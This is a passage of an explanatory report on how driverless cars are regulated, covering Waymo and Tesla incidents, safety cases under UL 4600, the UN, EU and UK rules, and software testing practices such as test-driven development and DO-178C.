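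On 9 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

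### Floods and construction zones

Waymo's two recalls in the spring of 2026 went differently because the company limited where its cars could drive. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water it could not safely cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred its cars from such roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

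The other fault took longer to understand. On 11 April one Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards, a problem the first measures evidently hadn't dealt with.

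Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, until it could find and fix the causes. It decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 8 June and updated the cars between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The complete fix came eleven weeks after the first event and six weeks after the Bay Area ones. By the company's own account, Waymo's committee led the response. Passengers noticed the problem too. One Bay Area couple told CBS News that their car had sped through a construction zone (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

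None of the filings for the three recalls mentions a collision, and the order on crash reporting doesn't cover near misses or traffic offences. NHTSA learned of these faults from the news, a school district's cameras and Waymo. A company that monitored its cars less closely or was less willing to report faults might have left the agency unaware for much longer. Still, NHTSA is now planning tests of driving ability partly in response to these failures, so they have helped to decide what regulators test, as the position predicts.

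### The Cybercab inquiry

NHTSA has so far published no finding from its audit of Tesla's certification. On 10 September 2026 the agency sent Tesla a special order, which obliges a company to answer under oath. It asked how a car without pedals could meet the rule on foot-operated brakes, and whether Tesla had tested the car with temporary controls and then removed them. It also asked whether Tesla had relied on physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis for each standard.

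Tesla had until 30 September to respond to NHTSA, asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Its public reply was a single sentence claiming the whole file as confidential business information, Rivers reported. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject that claim and require a public version. By early November the agency had not said that the Cybercab failed any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. A disagreement could end up in court, or the new brake and mirror rules could resolve much of it first.

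Passengers have been riding in the cars throughout. NHTSA's records listed eight Cybercab crashes within two months of the launch, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). Four were minor crashes involving driverless cars in Austin, and the Cybercab was not at fault in two of them. The other four happened with a test driver on board. Two of those caused injuries, but Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential. This secrecy weakens the argument that open scrutiny after launch can replace approval before it. The regulator can still read the descriptions and pursue its inquiry, but customers, insurers and researchers have to take the company's word.

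### Who carries the risk until a pattern appears

The main objection to this system is that it tests cars on the public. A recall can repair the software and a lawsuit can win damages, but neither can undo an injury. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or roughly 16 million miles between the first known school-bus violation and the end of the software update. Children in Austin had not agreed to take part in the test, and neither their parents nor their school district could make Waymo stop operating the cars.

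In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. The company said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given how close it was to a school at drop-off time, and a model of how a driver brakes can't answer that question.

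Supporters reply that people also put the public at risk while they learn, and learn much more slowly. A ticket for passing a school bus might make one driver more careful, but it doesn't change how others drive. Waymo updated every affected car within three weeks of approving the fix, without waiting for owners to bring them in. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo also said it was safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin.

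That comparison also depends on what share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. Suppose human drivers committed 5,000 violations in the first half of the school year, when Waymo's cars committed about 24. Waymo did better only if its share was more than about one in 200. Its statement doesn't give that share, and the true threshold is probably higher because human drivers have improved since the years of 10,000 violations.

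A software update can also introduce a fault across a fleet as quickly as it can fix one. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, but they don't all start making the same new mistake within the same two weeks. The school-bus problem came from an update that Waymo sent to its own cars, which no outsider had to test before release.

How quickly a problem is fixed also depends on how quickly someone notices it. School buses stop many times a day and carry cameras, so a pattern appeared within weeks. Suppose instead that a fault occurs once in 50 million miles and is likely to kill someone when it does. At two million miles a week, it would occur about twice a year in Waymo's fleet. At a company with a tenth of that mileage, it would occur about once in five years, and until then the company would have no crash to report and no reason to issue a recall.

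## The case for an audited safety case instead of a fixed test

A 20-mile driving test would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 50 million miles, since the chance of it appearing is about one in 2.5 million. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in software safety, thinks acceptance tests in general can prove a system unsafe, if something goes wrong during the test, but can never prove it safe. People who accept this argument want regulators to examine why the developer believes its car is safe, what evidence it has, including test drives, and how well the company is run.

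### What a driving test leaves out

Supporters of a driving test, such as Liu, compare the car with a learner driver. Koopman replies that a learner must be old enough as well as pass the test, and in most American states that means being 16. A 12-year-old who handles a car perfectly still gets no licence, because people doubt that she would notice when something was wrong with the car, or allow for another driver having a bad day. An examiner can't measure that judgement in half an hour, so the law uses age as a rough substitute.

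Software has no useful equivalent of a human driver's age. Koopman proposes using the rigour of its engineering instead. In his view, experience with other life-critical software has shown that nobody can judge its quality without also knowing how carefully its makers worked.

The comparison is imperfect because insurers can check from crash records whether older drivers are safer, but there are still too few driverless fleets to check whether careful engineering predicts fewer crashes. The word "prove" also makes the rule sound stronger than it is, since no evidence, including a safety case, can prove a car safe. A test with many runs can at least put a limit on how often the car is likely to fail in the situations tested. Koopman is still right that we learn little from a test about situations nobody thought to include. Liu partly accepts this, since he presented his test as a minimum,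 so the two disagree mainly about whether passing it should be enough to remove the driver.

### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a robotaxi developer wants to show that its cars will not drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. Its *claim* is that the cars will pass no more than 8 of every 100,000 such buses they meet. The *argument* is that a car can go wrong in only three ways, that the company has limited how often each can happen, and that the three limits add up to 8 per 100,000. The *evidence* supports each limit. All the figures here are invented.

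| How the car could pass the bus | Limit per 100,000 buses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the lights and the stop arm | 1 | In recordings of 400,000 stopped buses, the software missed 3 |
| The software sees the signals but decides to go | 2 | In 2 million simulated encounters, it decided wrongly 31 times |
| A remote assistant wrongly tells the car to go | 5 | Cars ask for help at 1 bus in 100, and in exercises assistants answered wrongly 1 time in 200 |

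A fleet that met 2,000 stopped buses every school day would commit a violation about once every six school days. The developer would have to argue that this rate is acceptable, perhaps by showing that human drivers do much worse.

An assessor can challenge the evidence, for example if hardly any of the 400,000 recordings come from foggy mornings, or if none of the simulated buses is half-hidden behind a truck. She can also challenge the argument by finding a fourth way the car could fail, such as taking a bend too fast to stop once it sees the bus.

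More than half of the risk in the table comes from the remote assistant, who would have no part in a track test of the car. The Waymo incident in Austin in January 2026 arose from remote assistance. An assessor who had seen a similar table a year earlier might have asked what the assistant could see on the screen.

She might also have missed it. Waymo published an account of its own approach to safety cases in 2023, two years before its cars began passing school buses. The software release that caused those violations affected the second row of the table, so the old evidence for that row no longer applied and the safety case as a whole was out of date.

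### UL 4600

The best-known standard for writing a safety case is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists what the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should address, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and people outside the car. Many entries are prompts, such as a type of road user or weather that a design team might forget, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment and measurements from the road that would reveal when a claim in the safety case is false.

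UL 4600 sets no pass mark for overall risk and no required number of miles. A company could follow it and still conclude that a fairly dangerous car was acceptable, but it would have to write down its reasons, and an assessor could disagree with them.

Carmakers use two older international standards that partly overlap with UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronics or software that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. All three standards are voluntary in the United States.

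### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN forum's rules for driverless systems make this approach law in countries that choose to apply them. The rules have two versions that share a technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the members of the 1958 treaty that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a non-binding template for members of the 1998 treaty, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established the GTR by consensus on 24 June, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

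In March, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The overall standard requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The draft GTR also had some specific requirements. For example, the system must detect and respond to objects relevant to driving, and its driving must not cause a collision. But Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements.

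The manufacturer must have a system for managing safety from development through the cars' years on the road, and auditors must check it periodically. An auditor might ask who can block a software release, and then look for a time when that person did. The rules also cover suppliers, because a camera supplier that changes a lens without telling the manufacturer could invalidate the evidence for the whole car. This safety management audit comes closest to Koopman's idea of a minimum age.

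Manufacturers may support their claims with simulation, track tests and road tests, but they have to show that the simulator is credible. Suppose the simulated car stops from 40 mph on wet asphalt in 30 metres and the real one needs 34. A simulated stop less than four metres short of a pedestrian might then have been a collision on the road. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), told NHTSA that the draft's credibility requirements went too far because they covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulator. That complaint seems fair if the simulator's predictions match track results, but weak if there are no track results to compare them with.

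In a safety case, the manufacturer describes the system and its operating domain, explains how the design deals with each hazard, and supports its claims with evidence. The safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and an independent reviewer must examine it. Much of what it has to cover depends on definitions. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with animals, asked the drafters to count animals as road users. Others replied that an annex already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, and some wondered whether cars would have to respond to insects. The experts left the question for a later meeting, so for now a manufacturer must consider a dog in the road even though the rules do not treat it as a road user.

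The authority can then run confirmatory tests to check some of the claims. A European Commission proposal to explain this part of the UN Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), suggests choosing test scenarios based on the system's features, its operating domain and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors may also consider the company's description of its system. They may test inside the operating domain, at its edge or outside it, for example to check that a car built for dry Texan streets does not set off in an ice storm.

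Unlike a published list, these tests can include scenarios the developer does not expect. But an assessor who takes her scenarios from the company's safety case may miss the same hazards the company missed. If the company never thought about traffic lights that lose power in a storm, its documents would not prompt her to test them. The proposal also allows virtual testing within the capability of the simulation tools in use. If the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, the simulator's errors will affect the authority's results too. Confirmatory testing is optional for countries that adopt the GTR, which the Alliance criticised as a source of uncertainty.

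Manufacturers must monitor how the cars perform after launch, notify authorities promptly of the most serious events and report periodically on wider trends. The cars must store data that investigators can retrieve.

The Alliance called the injury threshold for reporting too broad, because "medical attention" might cover someone who visits a pharmacy for a bandage. It preferred the thresholds in the US crash-reporting order.

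The drafters are also looking for measurements that give warning before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two such measurements on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These are good scores for such simple measures, but neither would have detected a car that drove smoothly past a school bus when nobody was in front of the car.

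### When the rules take effect

UN News said in June that UN Regulation No. 185 would probably enter into force in about a month. But under the United Nations notice, countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, which puts the date around 30 January 2027. A country can stay out by notifying its disagreement, or accept the regulation and postpone applying it. GTR No. 26 has existed since the June vote, but it has no force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. China's representative said in January that a national regulation based on the draft would add more detailed provisions.

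Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In November 2026, the forum received guidance on how manufacturers should support their claims and how authorities should handle applications. A workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October, and the drafting group has a mandate for another three years.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU already had most of this system in place. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles combines an audit of the company's safety management, an assessment of its safety concept, checks on simulators, and reports on vehicles in use. It also gives authorities a list of traffic scenarios to consider and tests to run, so it falls between a safety case and a driving test. The regulation at first covered only cars built in small numbers.

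The 2022 text went further than the UN drafters on how safe is safe enough. A footnote gave an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, and let a manufacturer use another measure if it could justify it. At an average of 25 mph, ten million hours is 250 million miles, which a fleet the size of Waymo's in autumn 2025 would need more than two years to drive, so nobody could confirm such a figure by road testing before launch. A company would have to argue from simulation, track results and smaller samples of driving that it met the limit, and an authority would have to judge the argument.

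The EU has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the new UN Regulation into its type-approval system, and manufacturers would then need approval under it to sell systems that drive without constant human attention.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the technical detail to later rules. Before authorising a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame.

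In 2025 the British government said it would bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help make deployment in Britain possible. The act and the UN rules fit together easily because both compare the car with much the same imaginary driver, but this also means Britain will have the same trouble measuring that driver.

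### The American attempts

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme similar to this approach, AV STEP. Companies that volunteered for closer oversight, including independent assessments of their safety processes, could have used a new route to exemptions. NHTSA said it was not writing a driving standard instead because the data, methods and metrics for one "do not yet exist". It withdrew the proposal in June 2026, the same month the United States voted for the GTR.

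That vote carries a mild obligation. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a new GTR, and to write to the UN forum with its reasons if it finds it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. One legal obstacle is that federal vehicle standards have to be objective, and "free from unreasonable risk" doesn't give a manufacturer a measurement to certify against.

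To get around this, the Alliance suggested that NHTSA could require the documents through an ordinary regulation, as it does with crash reports, and leave the vehicle standards alone. It could then audit a company's safety case without having to approve it before launch. That would fit American practice, but it would remove the main difference between a safety-case system and the present one, which is that somebody outside the company reads the argument before the public rides in the car.

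Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's powers over driverless vehicles and aim to replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. Replacing state rules may be unpopular. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports (2026), 52% of adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles operate in their communities, and 21% did not.

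For now NHTSA is offering voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on topics for a new version, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, behavioural competencies and work zones. The comment period runs for a year.

### The company writes its own exam

Consumer Reports supports safety cases in principle, but it warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The manufacturer chooses the claims and collects the evidence, and it has spent years and a lot of money on the product. Even honest engineers in that position tend to look for reasons to think the product is safe.

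A safety case can fail even after independent review. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft, and an independent adviser had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger.

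Defenders of the UN rules can point to several checks on a company that assesses its own system, including independent review, confirmatory tests and incident reports. The strength of these checks depends on who the reviewer is. The Alliance noted that the draft GTR did not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications she needs, or who is liable if she approves a system that later proves dangerous. It asked for permission to use internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, as ISO 26262 allows. An internal reviewer knows the system better and can read everything, but she has the same employer as the people she is reviewing. An outside reviewer can also miss problems, as the Nimrod's outside adviser did when he let the safety case through.

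Capacity is also a problem. The Alliance told NHTSA that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases to the depth the draft required, and that the draft gave no timetable for decisions and no way to appeal. The Alliance has an interest in light regulation, but its claim about capacity should worry people who want strict regulation even more, because assessors who can't follow an argument about machine learning will probably check only that each document exists and is signed.

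Fear of lawsuits pushes in the same direction. Under American rules, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents, and the Alliance asked for protection against the use of safety analyses as admissions. Without that protection, a plaintiff could use an engineer's note that "we are unsure how the car behaves when the sun is low" against the company. But the protection might also deprive an injured person of evidence that the company knew about the danger. Recalls and lawsuits work best when a company's doubts become known, but the risk of disclosure can discourage the company from writing those doubts down, which makes a safety case less useful.

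The design of the software may make the safety argument harder to write. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. These systems are attractive because they can respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps. But outsiders can see little of how such a model decides, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. In the school-bus example, the first two rows of the table would merge, because nobody could tell whether the car had failed to detect the flashing lights or had detected them and driven on anyway. The company would have to rely on results from the whole car, which is close to Saripalli's idea of judging driving software by what it does.

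### No clear pass mark

Carmakers and consumer advocates agree that "competent and careful" is too vague on its own. Consumer Reports asked for objective criteria that a manufacturer can certify against and NHTSA can check. The Alliance asked for scenario-based measures with acceptance criteria, and complained that without a definition of "sufficient" validation, companies face an endless obligation to test. The two groups generally want opposite things from regulation, so their agreement carries some weight. The public seems to want a test too. In the December 2024 survey, 79% supported a "vision test" of whether a driverless car can detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.

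Proposed guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let each manufacturer choose and explain its own definition of a competent and careful driver, without ranking the methods in advance. One company might compare its cars with crash records for local drivers, including drunk ones. Another might use a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica crash. The first benchmark is easier to beat, but both companies could truthfully report that they had met the standard.

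There is a reasonable argument for an audited safety case instead of a fixed test. A delivery robot on suburban streets and a truck on a motorway need different evidence, and a single threshold for both would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other. If regulators set the wrong threshold now, they would also have trouble changing it, as the rule about foot-operated brakes shows.

Flexibility is riskier where countries accept each other's approvals. A company could apply to the authority it expected to be most lenient and then sell in all the other countries. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered those that receive another country's approval. The British representative said it covered only the authority granting the approval. The countries would therefore rely heavily on one office's judgement, with no number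 that a second office could use to check it.

Regulators could require each company to name its own pass mark, but it would matter when the company did so. In the school-bus table, the limit for remote assistants is 5 in 100,000, and the evidence also comes to exactly 5 in 100,000. The developer may have chosen that limit two years earlier and built the system to meet it, or it may have measured the assistants first and written the limit to match. An assessor could not tell which from the finished safety case without a dated copy of the limits from before the exercises.

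## Tests written before the code in software engineering

Supporters of test plans fixed in advance want a dated list of tests and pass marks, written before anyone saw a result. Such a list would have helped the assessor of the school-bus safety case. People often call this "pre-registration", a term from clinical trials. Software engineers have other names for their closest practices, most of which fix less in advance than a trial register does.

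### Where pre-registration comes from

A company that wants to test a new drug enters the trial in a public register, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government opened in 2000. The entry names the treatment, the planned number of patients and the main outcome, for example the change in blood pressure after 12 weeks.

Suppose a drug does nothing, and its maker measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 1 in 20 chance of looking like a success by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the maker could then present that one as the purpose of the trial. In 2001 researchers reported that the antidepressant paroxetine worked in teenagers. It had done no better than a placebo on the two main outcomes in the original plan, and their paper emphasised outcomes that the plan had not included.

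Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. A company can still edit its entry, but the register keeps the earlier versions with their dates, so a reader can see whether the main outcome changed from blood pressure to headaches a month before the results came out.

### The V-model

Software engineers often draw a project as a letter V. The left arm runs down from a description of what the customer needs to the finished code, and the right arm runs up from tests of the smallest pieces to tests of the whole product. When engineers write each description on the left, they also plan the matching test on the right.

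Suppose a company is writing an emergency-braking function for a car. All the figures in this example are invented.

| What the team writes | Example | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| User need | The car should not hit a pedestrian who steps into the road | *Acceptance test*: the customer tries the finished car |
| System requirement | At up to 40 mph, the car brakes fully when it would reach a pedestrian in 1.5 seconds or less | *System test*: the car drives at a dummy on a track |
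| Architecture | The camera software sends the pedestrian's distance to the braking function | *Integration test*: the two programs run together on recorded video |
| Component design | The function divides distance by speed and compares the answer with 1.5 | *Component test*: the function runs alone on a computer |

Planning the test early exposes vague requirements while they are easy to fix. If the requirement were that the car should brake "in good time", the engineer planning the track test would have no pass mark and would have to ask for a number.

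The early plan is only an outline, though. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes a widely used standard for checking software, number 1012. In the 2005 edition (IEEE, 2005), engineers plan the system and acceptance tests while they analyse the requirements. They write the exact inputs and expected results while programmers are coding, and the step-by-step instructions for the acceptance test only in the test stage. So the team would decide early to test braking for pedestrians on a track, but might not choose the speeds until it had some idea of how the car performed. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) also covers hardware and whole systems.

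### Formal test plans and contracts

Another IEEE standard, 829, describes the documents testers should write. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted its 2008 version, with some exceptions, for software in the safety systems of power plants. According to the NRC's *Test Documentation for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013), the documents fall into three groups. Planning documents cover the approach and who is responsible for it. Specifications give the inputs, the steps and the acceptance criteria. Reports include a log of who ran each test and what they saw, and an account of anything unexpected.

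The NRC wants a plant operator who claims to follow the standard to complete the test documentation before implementation, when programmers normally write the code. Presumably this applies only to the plans and specifications, since nobody can log a test before running it. This is still one of the clearest official statements that tests should be written first. The NRC also requires every planned test to end in a positive result. If the software fails, the operator has to document the correction and test again, because the correction may have introduced a new error. The guidance doesn't limit the number of retests.

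IEEE, ISO and IEC have since replaced IEEE 829 with the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, whose third part covers test documents. Some professional testers campaigned against the series in 2014, partly because they thought it would reward paperwork over skilled testing. A long, dated and signed test plan can still omit an important case.

Contracts give someone outside the development team a reason to keep the pass mark fixed. Suppose a city orders 20 driverless shuttles and withholds the final payment until the shuttle stops for a dummy in 30 out of 30 runs. The maker knows the pass mark before it starts work and cannot lower it alone. But the two sides can agree to change the test, and contracts often let the supplier repair the product and try again, sometimes a set number of times before the customer can end the contract. The results usually stay private, so another city considering the same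 shuttle might never learn that it failed twice. Robotaxi passengers and the pedestrians around them have no such contract.

### Test-driven development

In test-driven development, a programmer writes each automated test just before the code that has to pass it. The programmer watches the test fail, makes it pass, tidies the code, and then repeats the cycle with the next test. The practice grew out of the Extreme Programming movement in the late 1990s, and Beck, an American programmer, published the best-known book on it in 2002.

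A programmer working on the braking function starts by listing situations it has to handle. She picks one, a pedestrian 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, and writes a few lines that give the function those numbers and check that the answer is "brake". The test fails because the function doesn't exist yet. If it had passed, she would know it wasn't checking anything. She then writes just enough code to pass this test and any earlier ones, tidies the code without changing what it does, and picks another situation. Shore, in *Test-Driven Development*, says the steps should be small enough that the programmer gets feedback within a minute or two.

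Her next test puts the pedestrian 16 metres away, where the function should not brake yet. The following test uses 15 metres, which the car would cover in exactly 1.5 seconds. This test fails because she wrote "less than 1.5" and the requirement was 1.5 or less. While fixing this, she notices that a parked car has a speed of zero, so the function would try to divide by zero. She adds that case to her list.

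The list of tests is supposed to grow as the code is written. In *Canon TDD* (2023), Beck warns against writing all the tests at the start, because passing the first one may change a decision that affects all the others. He also warns programmers not to delete a check to make a test appear to pass, and not to copy the program's own answer into the test as the expected result. A test changed in either way could no longer catch the fault it was written for.

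Test-driven development is a poor model for a plan settled before work begins, because it fixes one expected result at a time, often for only a few minutes, and the same person usually writes the test and the code. MOOC.fi's *What is TDD*, part of a Finnish online course, cites a 2017 study in which only 12% of the developers who said they practised test-driven development actually did. Researchers have also run experiments to study whether it produces better software.

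### Aircraft software under DO-178C

Aviation has the most demanding of these practices. Airliner software normally follows DO-178C, a document from the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to meet the agency's rules, but not the only way. A company that uses it for this purpose must follow it in all applicable respects.

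The company first gives the software a level from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D. Earlier versions prescribed more of the process, according to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide by Jama Software, which sells tools for this work. Now the company has more choice of methods but has to produce evidence that it met each objective.

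The *DO-178C Introduction White Paper*, from the consultancy AFuzion, lists five plans and three standards that a company needs before development. These cover matters such as how the company will satisfy the authorities and control quality, but they don't contain the tests themselves. Engineers can write the tests later, as long as they base them on the requirements.

If the programmer had written her tests by reading her own code, she would have seen "less than 1.5" and written a test that requires the car not to brake at exactly 1.5 seconds. The code would have passed with the mistake still in it. Someone working from the requirement would write a test that requires the car to brake at 1.5 seconds, and the code would fail it, revealing the mistake.

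Engineers also have to trace the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. For each requirement, they must be able to find the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so they can spot any requirement that has no test. For each piece of code, they must be able to find the requirement behind it. Code with no requirement might be a switch that a programmer added to turn off the brakes during debugging and forgot to remove.

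They then measure *coverage*, how much of the code the tests have run. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to make every decision in the code come out both ways, and Level A adds a stricter rule about the conditions within each decision.

The braking function shows why the stricter rule exists. Suppose the car should brake only if a pedestrian is in its path *and* it would reach them within 1.5 seconds, but the programmer typed "or" by mistake. In one test, a pedestrian is in the path and little time is left, and the car correctly brakes. In another, the path is clear and there is plenty of time, and the car correctly carries on. These two tests produce both possible decisions but miss the mistake. For Level A, engineers must also show that each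 condition can change the result by itself, so they would have to add a test with a pedestrian who is in the path but still far away. The faulty function would brake in that test when it shouldn't.

At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require checking by someone other than the author. Before the software is approved, a company may revise a requirement, its tests and its code many times. If the company changes the software after approval, it must analyse what the change could affect and repeat any verification the analysis shows is necessary.

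Some automotive projects use similar methods with less separation between developers and testers. Eclipse S-CORE's *Software Verification Plan*, a draft from an open-source project building basic software for cars, requires tests linked to every requirement and full statement coverage for safety-related code. Developers write the tests alongside the code. The same person may write a small piece of code and its test, but someone else has to review them. The plan's target of no failed tests applies to each finished contribution, so a contributor may fail a test many times before submitting.

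Code coverage would reveal little about the part of a driverless car that recognises pedestrians. That part is usually a neural network, which does almost the same calculations for every image, so a single photograph could run nearly all of its code. No line of that code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a child in a raincoat". Engineers can still test the network against requirements, but they lose much of the evidence that makes the aviation method persuasive.

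### Independent verification and validation

NASA and IEEE define *independent verification and validation* as checks by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* explains each kind of independence. Technical independence means the checkers did not help build the system. Managerial independence means they belong to a different organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report what they find without the developer's approval. Financial independence means a group outside the development organisation controls the budget.

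Financial independence, the third condition in NASA's definition of independence, is hard to meet in the car industry. A German technical service that tests a car before type approval didn't build the car and has its own managers, so it would meet the first two conditions. But the carmaker pays for the work, which makes the service's financial independence doubtful.

NASA has a separate facility for this work. According to NASA's *SWE-141*, a page from an older version of its software handbook, the projects it checked did not fund the facility. Human space flights needed its services, as did projects that would cost more than $1 billion or carry significant radioactive material.

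According to NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the facility's checkers ask three questions: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and whether it will respond as expected in adverse conditions. For the braking function, the questions are whether the car brakes for a pedestrian, whether it ignores a plastic bag, and what it does when the sun blinds the camera. A team that wrote its tests only from the requirement in the example might cover the first and omit the other two.

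The checkers examine the test plans as well as the results. They look for missing requirements, rare or invalid inputs, and values at the limits of what the software should handle. They also check that any simulator is accurate enough for the tests. For the braking function, an outsider could help most by reviewing the test plan and asking why all the track tests are at 25 mph when the requirement goes up to 40.

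NASA revised the framework in 2021 because its checkers, too, had recently overlooked some requirements. They had concentrated on requirements that the project would test and gave too little attention to those it would check in other ways, such as by inspection. They can't examine everything, so they concentrate on the software with the highest risk.

NASA doesn't expect requirements to stay fixed either. Project managers must track how often requirements change, because frequent changes can be an early sign of trouble. They must also record every defect and track it until it is resolved. A project can accept a defect without fixing it, but must record why.

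### When the requirement is wrong

The braking function now does exactly what its requirement describes. Suppose the car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow it by 7 metres per second every second. The team requires the car to avoid contact in all 30 test runs at 25 mph, and it does. A colleague then tests it at higher speeds.

| Speed | Distance from the dummy when the function brakes | Distance the car needs to stop | Result |
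|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 16.8 m | 12.3 m | Stops 4.5 m short |
| 35 mph | 23.5 m | 22.2 m | Stops 1.3 m short |
| 40 mph | 26.8 m | 28.2 m | Hits the dummy at about 10 mph |

The requirement was wrong, because the distance a car covers in 1.5 seconds doubles when its speed doubles, but its braking distance quadruples. The programmer implemented the requirement correctly and the component tests correctly checked for it, so the function passes verification but fails validation.

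The team could replace the rule with a better one, in which the car brakes when the distance to the pedestrian falls to

0.3 × *v* + *v*² ÷ 14 + 2

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, the second is the braking distance, and the third is a margin of 2 metres. At 40 mph, braking would now start about 30 metres away and the car would stop in time. But at 10 metres per second it would start only 12 metres away, so two of the programmer's first three tests would fail, because they require braking at 14 and 15 metres, and she would have to rewrite them. If the company had frozen every test on the first day, it would have had to keep tests that enforced a dangerous rule.

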